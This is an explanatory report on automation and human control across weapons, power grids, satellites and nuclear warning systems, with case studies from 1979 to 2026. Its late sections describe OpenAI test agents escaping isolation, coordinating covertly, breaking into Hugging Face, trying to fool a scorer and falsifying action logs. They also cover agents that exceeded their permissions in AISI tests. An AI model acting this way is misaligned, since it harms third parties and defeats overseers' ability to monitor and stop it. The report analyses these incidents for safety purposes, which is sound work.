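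In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The deadline was in early September, but no replacement seems to have become public, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the policy.

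The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are "controllable", which it defines as able to be monitored and corrected as needed. A human on the loop could satisfy that definition. According to NDTV, the targeting doctrine that Bloomberg reviewed warns that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", though the Pentagon says its AI doesn't currently select or strike targets autonomously. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply such equipment, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

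CSIS argues that the directive should also treat the chain of software that leads to an attack as a weapon system. This would close a gap, because a program that finds and ranks targets isn't an autonomous weapon under the current definitions if an officer makes the final selection, even though it may influence who dies more than the missile does. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI.

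### Two more years in Geneva

Countries discuss international rules on these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

By early September 2026 diplomats had a draft text. American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on the last day of their session getting parts of it removed, according to Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian article relaying Washington Post reporting. The removed parts required AI systems to behave predictably and reliably, and a person to check targets identified by AI before an attack. The account relies on three unnamed people who knew about the closed meeting. If it is right, the two governments rejected a human check at the point where approved AI advice is most likely to cause harm.

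The treaty's review conference ended early on 21 November after overnight talks. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to write an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026.

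The International Committee of the Red Cross, which works to uphold the laws of war, regretted the outcome. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest. A month before the conference, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed negotiations. Phalanx would probably remain legal under the Red Cross plan, since it fires at missiles. Harpy is a harder case, because it aims at equipment that usually has people around it.

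Consensus brings in the countries that make most of these weapons, but it also lets them weaken the rules. The Khaama Press report quotes Brazil's ambassador complaining that technology is moving faster than diplomacy. A separate treaty among willing states could be stricter and quicker to negotiate, but it wouldn't bind the three governments that matter most here.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

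Early in 2026 the Pentagon began requiring AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) lists weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations among the uses Anthropic did allow.

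Anthropic's main argument about weapons is that today's models aren't reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own, as TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports. The Pentagon replies that private companies should not dictate how the armed forces operate. It also fears that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes. In court, the government pointed to an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, and to a possible operation that Anthropic had objected to as a breach of its terms.

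"Lawful" is a loose limit, because the directive bans no particular autonomous weapon and the Geneva talks have produced no treaty that does. Anthropic's restriction was tighter than American policy on this point. The Pentagon can reasonably answer that elected officials should set the limit, and that a contract with one supplier is an odd place for it.

On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, although the government could have chosen another supplier. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), the label had historically applied only to foreign adversaries. In March the department formally designated the company under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court.

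The courts reached different results, though they agreed on some of the facts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California found the designation under one of the laws "illegal and baseless", and concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she described Claude as no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. That law covers technology whose maker may "manipulate" how it works, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, however good the motive. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

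In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet, so the Pentagon may still exclude Claude from its supply chain, and contractors who use Claude in government work face legal and practical risks.

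In this case, the Pentagon worries that a model will fail to act when an officer gives a lawful order, and Anthropic worries that officers will give a model authority it can't use well. Neither fears a machine that acts without permission. Nuclear planners would call the first a worry about "always" and the second a worry about "never". A refusal learned in training is a rather poor form of "never", because nobody can be sure in advance exactly which requests will trigger it, and it is harder to test than a lock on the weapon.

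The dispute also raises the question of who can switch a model off. In his June memorandum, Trump told agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A commander in battle would want that guarantee. But a maker that can disable its model remotely can also stop it if it starts to misbehave, so a government that removes this ability has to provide a substitute. Anthropic seems to have had little of this ability. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate its government model after deployment.

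### Why nobody approves each switch on a power grid

Automatic action is far more common on a power grid than in any army. A **protective relay** measures the current and voltage on a line and opens a circuit breaker when the readings look like a short circuit. The relay and breaker together usually take 50 to 100 milliseconds to cut off a nearby fault. A person needs about 250 milliseconds just to react to a light. A fault that lasted until an operator noticed it, understood it and pressed a button could wreck equipment and throw nearby generators out of step with the rest of the grid.

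**Automatic generation control** works more slowly. Every few seconds a computer in the control centre calculates how far its area is from its targets and tells power stations to produce more or less. In simplified form, the calculation is:

error = (actual exports − planned exports) + *B* × (actual frequency − target frequency)

*B* is the amount of power the area should contribute for each hertz of frequency deviation. Suppose the area planned to export 500 megawatts but is exporting 450, the frequency is 59.98 hertz instead of 60, and *B* is 1,000 megawatts per hertz. The error is −50 − 20 = −70, so the area's power stations need to produce 70 megawatts more. A power station could receive an instruction every four seconds, or 21,600 a day. Someone could approve the formula, but approving each result would be pointless, and no one could do it attentively.

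If a large power station fails, relays may have to cut off some customers within seconds to save the rest of the grid. Generators slow down when demand exceeds supply, so the frequency drops. The initial rate is roughly the normal frequency times the missing share of supply, divided by 2*H*, where *H* is the number of seconds for which the spinning machines could meet demand from their stored kinetic energy alone. On a 60-hertz grid with 10% of supply missing and an *H* of 4 seconds, the frequency falls by 60 × 0.1 ÷ 8 = 0.75 hertz a second. At that rate, it would reach 59.3 hertz in just under a second. Around that level, relays in eastern North America begin **automatic load shedding**, cutting off blocks of customers in an order that engineers set beforehand.

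| Function | Typical response | What people settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | 0.05 to 0.1 seconds nearby, up to a second or two as a backup | Which readings count as a fault |
| Automatic load shedding | A few tenths of a second once frequency crosses the limit | The limit, and who loses power |
| Automatic generation control | A new instruction every few seconds | The targets, and each power station's share |
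| Operator in a control room | Minutes | |

### The blackout of 2003

The final report of the official American and Canadian investigation, published in 2004, describes how this arrangement can fail. At 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working. The operators' screens still showed readings, but nobody in the control room noticed that the alarms had stopped. The computers running the software then failed, and technicians restarted them without knowing that the alarms were still not working.

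Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees, and relays correctly disconnected each one. The power moved to other lines, which grew hotter and failed in turn. People at neighbouring companies phoned to ask about strange readings, but the operators trusted their screens, which showed no alarms. Like the officers in *WarGames*, the operators had information from outside the faulty system, but they didn't act on it for a long time.

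At 16:05:57 a relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line, which had no short circuit. Relays of this kind divide voltage by current and treat a low result as a sign of a fault. For example, if voltage falls to 90% of normal while current doubles, the result falls to 45% of normal. An overloaded line can therefore look like a distant short circuit, and this relay's settings didn't distinguish between the two. Lines and generators then disconnected across the region, most within a few minutes. By 16:13 more than 500 generating units had shut down, and about 50 million people had lost power.

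No machine went outside its instructions. The relays applied their settings, and the alarm software stopped. Wiener's comparison with a patient who can't sense his own body fits the operators well. They had working controls and almost two hours to use them, but didn't know they needed to.

The investigators found that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star failed might have prevented the wider blackout, but FirstEnergy had no automatic system there to do it when voltage fell. The relays also protected most of the equipment from damage, so companies could restore power in hours or days. The blackout is therefore not evidence that the grid had too much automation. Above all, the operators lacked a separate check to alert them that their alarms had stopped working.

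### Where AI advises and where it commands

The relays and load-shedding schemes described here follow fixed rules that an engineer can read. AI on the grid mostly advises operators. It forecasts demand and the output of wind and solar farms, looks for signs of failing equipment, and suggests actions.

AI is allowed to control equipment mainly where a mistake would waste money or cause discomfort, and where other equipment can prevent more serious harm. For instance, software decides when some large batteries charge and discharge. In 2018 Google put an AI system in direct control of cooling in several of its data centres. The system chose new settings every five minutes, and the ordinary control system checked them against safety limits before applying them. Operators could take over at any time.

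In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers machine learning, language models and AI agents. Operational technology includes industrial control systems, the computers that run physical plant. The guidance mainly recommends understanding the particular risks, asking whether the job needs AI at all, setting up clear responsibility and testing, and keeping human oversight and a way to fail safely. The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions. They also prefer designs that send data out of the control network for analysis without giving the AI a permanent connection back into that network.

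That last recommendation would let AI read data but not issue commands, which would help against both takeover and an AI exceeding its instructions. It is only advice, though, and a company under pressure to cut costs may decide that an agent able to operate equipment is worth the risk. The agencies also want staff to keep the skills to run the plant without AI, so that manual operation remains a usable fallback.

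### Satellites that change course

Satellites have to avoid each other and debris. Operators traditionally study each collision warning, decide whether to move the satellite, and send a command. SpaceX has automated this for its Starlink network of thousands of satellites. Ground systems send the satellites tracking data about other objects. If the estimated chance of a collision is above a set limit, the satellite plans and makes a small change of course without a fresh human order. SpaceX told American regulators that its satellites made about 144,000 such manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025, or nearly 800 a day.

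SpaceX automates collision avoidance because there are so many decisions to make, not because they are urgent, since a warning often comes hours or days ahead. It adds to the number by having its satellites dodge at a much lower risk of collision than most operators do. Two satellites that both dodge automatically could move into each other's path, so NASA and SpaceX agreed in 2021 that Starlink satellites would move and NASA's would normally stay on course. Rival armies would find it much harder to agree on such a rule in advance.

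In April 2023 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at Wuhan University had let an AI system on the ground direct a small satellite, Qimingxing-1, for 24 hours without human orders as an experiment. The AI chose places on Earth and turned the satellite to photograph them. The places included Patna, an Indian city with an old army regiment nearby, and the Japanese port of Osaka, which American warships sometimes visit. The researchers reportedly wrote that their approach broke the existing rules of mission planning.

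People usually give a satellite its tasks, but the Chinese team had authorised its AI to choose freely for a day, so the AI broke no rule its makers had given it. The experiment attracted attention because the AI chose sites with military connections in countries that have tense relations with China. Most public knowledge of it comes from one report on the team's own paper, and that report doesn't settle why the AI chose those sites. It may have learned from earlier requests that military sites are interesting. Letting a satellite choose what to photograph wasn't new. From the early 2000s until 2017, NASA's Earth Observing-1 carried software that noticed events such as volcanic eruptions and floods and scheduled further pictures of them by itself.

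An unwanted photograph does little harm, and operators can turn the camera away afterwards. Acting without a fresh order would be more dangerous for a satellite with an engine that could approach another country's early-warning satellite. That country might mistake the approach for the start of an attack, and the operators of the approaching satellite might not know why it had moved.

### How a nuclear launch differs

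| | Time available | Can people undo it? | How far the effects spread | Manual control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's defensive gun | Seconds | No | Usually a few kilometres | Available, but too slow against several missiles |
| Grid relay | Less than a tenth of a second | Usually, by closing the breaker | Usually one line, rarely a region | Too slow to replace it, but useful for restoring power |
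| Satellite avoiding a collision | Hours or days | Mostly, at the cost of fuel | One or two satellites, unless they collide | Practical for a few satellites, not for thousands |
| Nuclear launch | Minutes, or much longer with hidden submarines | No | Whole countries | Available, and the normal method |

The best reasons for automating the first three don't apply to nuclear weapons. A relay has to act before a person could react, and Starlink satellites make too many manoeuvres for people to approve each one. A nuclear launch is a single decision, and even the short time a president might have to decide is thousands of times longer than a relay takes to act.

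People also have more experience with some of these systems than with others. Relays operate so often that engineers can study thousands of cases and correct the settings that worked badly, as they did after the 2003 blackout. Naval crews can practise by firing Phalanx at target drones. Nuclear war allows no such practice, as Wiener saw, so a good record on the grid gives little reason to trust an automatic launch system.

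These systems are less separate than they appear in the table. The Nation quotes General John Hyten, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the American armed forces, as saying in 2020 that the planned network for conventional forces and NC3 were "intertwined" and had to inform each other. An automatic air defence battery has no control over nuclear weapons, but if it shot down the wrong aircraft during a crisis, it could help convince a president that war had begun.

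The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended "automated escalation tripwires" to stop machines from escalating a conflict. Power engineers already have something similar. In 2003, as a power failure spread, relays cut most of New England off from New York, and that area kept its power. This worked partly because every company on the grid wanted the failure to stop. In a war, each side would have to trust that its enemy's tripwire was real and that its own wouldn't leave it defenceless.

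## False alarms, accidents and agents that exceeded their instructions

Computers have reported nuclear attacks that weren't happening, fired on friendly aircraft, and broken into another company's servers during a test. These incidents are better evidence than films or arguments because investigators can often establish what the system did, why, and who or what stopped it. In the older cases a machine worked from wrong information, whereas in some of the cases from 2026 an AI agent went beyond what its owners allowed in order to complete a task.

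### An exercise on the live screens, 1979

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which at the time controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Fighters took off from bases in the United States and Canada, and the president's airborne command post took off without him on board.

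The missiles were part of a test scenario that had got into the live warning system. Scott Sagan writes in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that NORAD could not reproduce the exact failure afterwards, so the usual account, that a technician loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, may be too simple.

Officers ended the alarm within minutes by contacting the radar and satellite stations directly, none of which had detected a missile. The check worked because the false data had entered somewhere between the sensors and the screens, leaving the sensor readings correct. *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (GAO, 1981) blamed poor management as well as unsuitable computers. The Air Force set up a separate centre for testing software.

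The episode closely resembles the first half of *WarGames*, released three and a half years later, except that no computer was trying to win a game. It is good evidence that the military can launch aircraft in response to a false attack before anyone has checked whether it is real, but no evidence that a machine might start one on purpose.

### A faulty chip, 1980

Early on 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and seconds later 220. The Pentagon's displays showed different numbers. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. But NORAD's sensors had detected no launches, and the changing numbers on the screens didn't fit the pattern of an attack, so officers called off the alert.

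Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated and issued a report that October. NORAD's computers constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing 46-cent chip changed some of the zeros to 2s, so 000 could become 002 or 220. The equipment lacked the routine error checks that would have exposed the change.

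The same alarm happened again three days later, while engineers were keeping the equipment running to try to catch the fault. Bomber crews started their engines a second time. The repeat allowed the engineers to find the faulty chip.

Hart and Goldwater's report also gives rare figures on how often officers handled doubtful signals. In the 18 months to the end of June 1980, they held 3,703 routine conferences about possible missile launches, nearly seven a day, and another 147 to evaluate a possible threat. Four alarms were escalated further. The 147 evaluations amount to about 98 a year. If officers mistook 1 in 10,000 of those possible threats for a real attack, a rate chosen purely for illustration, they would make that mistake roughly once a century.

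Practice made officers good at dismissing false alarms, but it could also make them careless. Marshall Shulman, an adviser to the secretary of state, wrote after the 1979 alarm that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

### Petrov's decision, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet warning system Oko reported one American missile launch, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in the bunker that received the satellite data. Less than four weeks earlier, the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations with the United States were very bad.

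The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds at an angle the designers hadn't allowed for, and the satellite's sensors registered it as the heat of rocket engines. The software reported a launch with high confidence.

Petrov was unsure. According to Klare, he waited before informing his superiors and then told them he believed the warning was a computer error. In later interviews he gave several reasons, including that he knew the system was new and didn't fully trust it, and that he thought the United States would begin a war with far more than five missiles. Ground radars, which could detect missiles only later in their flight, never found any.

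No official inquiry is public, so the story depends heavily on what Petrov and his former commander said years afterwards. It probably also exaggerates his power. Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors would have had radar data before the missiles arrived, though very little time to consider it. Russia's mission to the United Nations stated in 2006 that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, though a government has its own reasons for saying so.

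Petrov's reasoning worked because he had an idea, independent of the satellite data, of what a real attack would look like. The same reasoning would have misled him if the Americans had launched a small attack. His decision is therefore good evidence that a person with independent knowledge can stop a false alarm, but weaker evidence that the next person in his position will do so.

### Patriots and allied aircraft, 2003

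On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the plane's course and descent fitted the criteria.

The British board of inquiry found several causes. The criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so its crew had less information about other aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired.

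The second shootdown, on 2 April, came closer to a machine acting alone. A Patriot battery tracked what appeared to be a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, a commander ordered the launchers made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready. The missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The false track probably came from interference between Patriot radars operating close together.

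Nobody seems to have decided to fire at that moment, but the system's settings allowed it to fire when it was ordered to get ready. In the terms used for nuclear weapons, this was delegated authority combined with false input, made worse because people didn't realise what they had delegated.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. Designers had expected heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were nine missile attacks and about 41,000 flights by allied aircraft. If Patriot mistook only 1 in 10,000 of those flights for a missile, it would still produce about four false targets alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the "missiles" would be friendly planes. The board wanted operators to be more involved and to have a better picture of the airspace.

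These shootdowns are the most serious of the older cases, because people died and automation was partly responsible. They show that a mostly reliable system can be dangerous when almost everything it tracks is friendly. Both batteries fired at objects that met the criteria people had set, so the shootdowns aren't examples of a system exceeding its limits.

### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) described for CNN how an intelligence report circulated through the American armed forces during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept it.

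An analyst at Special Operations Command put information about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Commanders are used to trusting documents in that format, so the second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first by making a guess look like the product of the normal process.

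Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the mistake and called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

This account rests on four anonymous sources. US Central Command did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and the Pentagon did not answer CNN. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* attributes the story to the Department of War, but no official account seems to be public. The claim that the mistake almost started a war is one person's judgement, and China might have responded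 to a boarding with only a protest.

The chatbot had no access to ships or aircraft, and it answered the question it was given, so what happened can be explained without supposing that it went rogue. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, told the Daily Caller News Foundation, whose article The Western Journal carried, that the chatbot was neither an autonomous weapon nor a tool designed for choosing targets. He said the analyst probably shouldn't have used it in this way.

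In the case of the ship, humans clearly received bad advice, and they came close to approving it, because an operation was under way before anyone checked. Officials could still find the error by going back to the evidence behind the report. They had time to do this because a ship moves slowly, but a president warned of a missile would not.

In the strike on the school in Minab, earlier in the same war, people did not find the error in time. The Western Journal relays Bloomberg's report that Pentagon investigators blamed old intelligence, flawed imagery and too much reliance on the Maven Smart System, the military's AI targeting software. Lynch pointed out that old intelligence can mislead people without AI, and compared the strike to the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which resulted from bad map information.

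One source told CNN that similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. Officials said the agencies had no single set of rules for using AI and that analysts felt pressure to produce reports faster.

### The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the best-documented case of AI agents taking serious action outside their permitted scope. OpenAI and three outside researchers published separate accounts on 26 August.

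The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve some data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI runs such tests before releasing a model to find out how dangerous it might be. The company intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents got round this isolation and used an unapproved shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. But of the 533 that had been active on it for several hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in.

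The attackers ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI research model did most of this. Greenblatt (2026) estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other main OpenAI model in the tests, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

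#### Why they did it

Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the flaw they target can't be exploited. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the work. They could have submitted the flag and passed, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how they had obtained it. But the agents had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring system would check this.

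So the agents tried to make their cheating look legitimate. Early accounts, such as one from Fortune (2026), reported that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers. Wijk and colleagues found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. The whole attack was meant to get past an obstacle that didn't exist, and it didn't raise the agents' scores.

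This is close to what Wiener warned about in 1960. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking ability, but the agents pursued a passing score. OpenAI found that training had made the problem worse. During an earlier training run for the research model, agents increasingly searched their surroundings for hidden files and test code, and training rewarded them when this worked. OpenAI also blames the model's tendency to keep trying tasks that looked impossible, and training on group work, which seems to have taught agents to cooperate even where they weren't meant to.

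The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised they were acting outside their task. One wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

No one with the authority to approve the attack had said anything. The agents had nothing like the codes that missile crews check, so a message from another agent was enough to make them act. OpenAI is now trying to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, but training is a weaker safeguard than a code that an agent cannot forge.

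Some agents refused. One called the activity on the board "clearly unethical" and left, while others objected to particular tactics or sabotaged a transfer of private data. Copies of the same model therefore behaved differently depending on their task and what they had read. The refusals are somewhat reassuring, but 700 agents still took part, and their owners could not have relied on the ones that objected.

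Agents volunteered to damage or end their own runs so that the group could learn about the scoring system. This fits badly with the simplest version of Omohundro's argument that a system will protect itself so that it can finish its task. It looks more like Bostrom's qualification that software may put little weight on preserving a particular copy as long as something continues to pursue the goal. The volunteers often gave up little, however, because recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their time or had already seen the flag, which the group thought would disqualify them.

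Agents also learned to falsify parts of the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they studied, though every instance they saw was a small and obvious test. The stated purpose was nearly always to deceive the automated scorer, and only rarely people. That distinction matters when judging motives, but less to an investigator, who needs a true record whoever the falsification was meant for.

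#### Who stopped them

People had several chances to intervene before the attack, as the timeline shows.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for each other during training and reached the internet | One OpenAI team noticed in late May, but the leaders of the July response didn't understand how far it went |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded an internal OpenAI service until it failed | Security staff closed one route, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
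| 8 July | Set up a new message board | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 13–19 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | An OpenAI alert on 19 July led staff to begin stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and said so publicly |

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes how Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems without knowing whose agents were responsible. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Many agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine why. The other agents then spent six days on OpenAI's own network.

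Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that OpenAI missed several warnings. When its staff rebuilt the overloaded service, they erased the agents' first message board without realising what it was, but the agents had a new one within days.

The tests also ran without many of the protections that OpenAI uses for its customers. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software that normally surround ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It concluded that its system for monitoring agents' reasoning, which wasn't running during these tests, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

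Those two findings are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI alone, which has an interest in showing that its commercial products are safer than its experiments. The independent inquiry did not cover the safeguards. A hundredfold reduction also leaves some risk when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. If 700 agents had joined an attack without the protections, about seven would remain after such a reduction, although so few agents might never have found each other.

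The outside researchers had good access but spent only six days at OpenAI. They mostly studied events from 7 to 13 July, and had to use AI to go through transcripts that were too long for people to read. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but they wrote that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

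#### What the break-in is evidence of

The break-in meets the strict definition of unauthorised action. Nobody at OpenAI ordered it or approved it in advance, and nobody there has claimed that it fell within the agents' instructions. It was also a takeover in a limited sense, because the agents gained control of computers that no one had connected them to.

OpenAI had built an isolated environment with one approved opening so that agents could install software, and the agents used that opening to get out. Their escape supports the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that a system might get past the barriers around it. Military networks have similar openings, but nothing the agents did would have got them past a launch crew's physical keys.

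The break-in is poor evidence that AI agents want power or intend to hurt people. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and the agents' reasoning was mostly about their scores. The break-in was also not a loss of control in the narrow sense, because people stopped the agents, though it took them over a week. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

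### Two smaller cases

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8% of runs. With so few runs, the true rate for similar tests could plausibly be from about 4% to 14%.

The 19 unsanctioned actions were also clustered in just 10 of the 122 runs. If they had been distributed at random, about 18 runs would have contained at least one. One possible reason is that some tasks led to more unsanctioned actions than others, as the impossible tasks did in ExploitGym. Another is that an agent that has crossed one limit may go on to cross others. In either case, it would make sense to stop a run at the first unsanctioned action.

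A count like this is a poor measure of severity, because reading a forbidden file and attacking a server would each count as one action. It is still useful because it includes the 112 runs in which no such action occurred, whereas most incident reports leave out uneventful cases.

In the other case, an OpenAI agent reached a real government system and opened non-public files on an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Opening a file doesn't change records or shut anything down, so this was much less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face. But once a file has been read, that is hard to undo. The case shows that an agent can exceed its permission just by reading files, which a rule against giving commands would not have covered.

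### Wrong information and exceeded permission

The Chinese ship case belongs with the older incidents, even though it involved a modern chatbot, because the important difference between the cases is whether the system went beyond what people had allowed.

| Case | Was the information wrong? | Did the system exceed its permission? | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Yes, test data looked real | No | Officers asked the sensor stations |
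| NORAD, 1980 | Yes, a chip changed the numbers | No | Officers compared the screens with the sensors |
| Oko, 1983 | Yes, sunlight looked like rockets | No | Petrov doubted it, and radars found nothing |
| Patriot, 2003 | Yes, aircraft looked like missiles | No | Nothing |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Yes, a chatbot misidentified cargo | No | Officials went back to the evidence |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Partly, agents misunderstood the scoring | Yes | Hugging Face cut off access, then OpenAI stopped the tests |

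One way to tell the two kinds of failure apart is to imagine that the system had correct information. NORAD's screens would then have shown no missiles, the Patriots would have had no reason to fire, and the chatbot would have described an ordinary cargo, or at least a different one.

A factual mistake contributed to the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had known that nobody would check how they got the flag, they could have submitted it and might never have attacked anyone. But correct information would not have made them respect their limits, because they would still have cheated and had already left their isolated environments before the attack.

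The remedies differ too. Engineers can correct a false input by adding an independent source, and the fault doesn't adapt to the fix. The faulty chip in 1980 produced the same error three days later, which helped engineers find it. When OpenAI closed one route in July 2026, the agents found another. People who repair such a system have to expect it to try something else, as a human intruder would.

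Independent sensors also wouldn't help much against an agent that exceeds its permission, because the agent may already understand the situation. At Hugging Face, several agents described their actions as unauthorised while carrying them out. The useful safeguards there would have been narrower access, monitoring that worked as fast as the agents did, and someone with the power and information to stop the tests in May.

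An agent in a weapon system could receive a false report of an attack and also bypass obstacles to its task, which would be more dangerous than either failure alone. None of these cases combined the two failures in a system that could fire a weapon.

### What is missing from the record

The 2026 break-in involved ordinary computer systems, where a company can replace passwords and rebuild servers afterwards. The agents did not control weapons or power grids. Engineers who run a power grid can learn from how the agents escaped, but they can't use the incident to estimate how likely an agent is to open the wrong breaker. The Patriots controlled weapons, but they followed fixed criteria and had no task they could pursue by other means.

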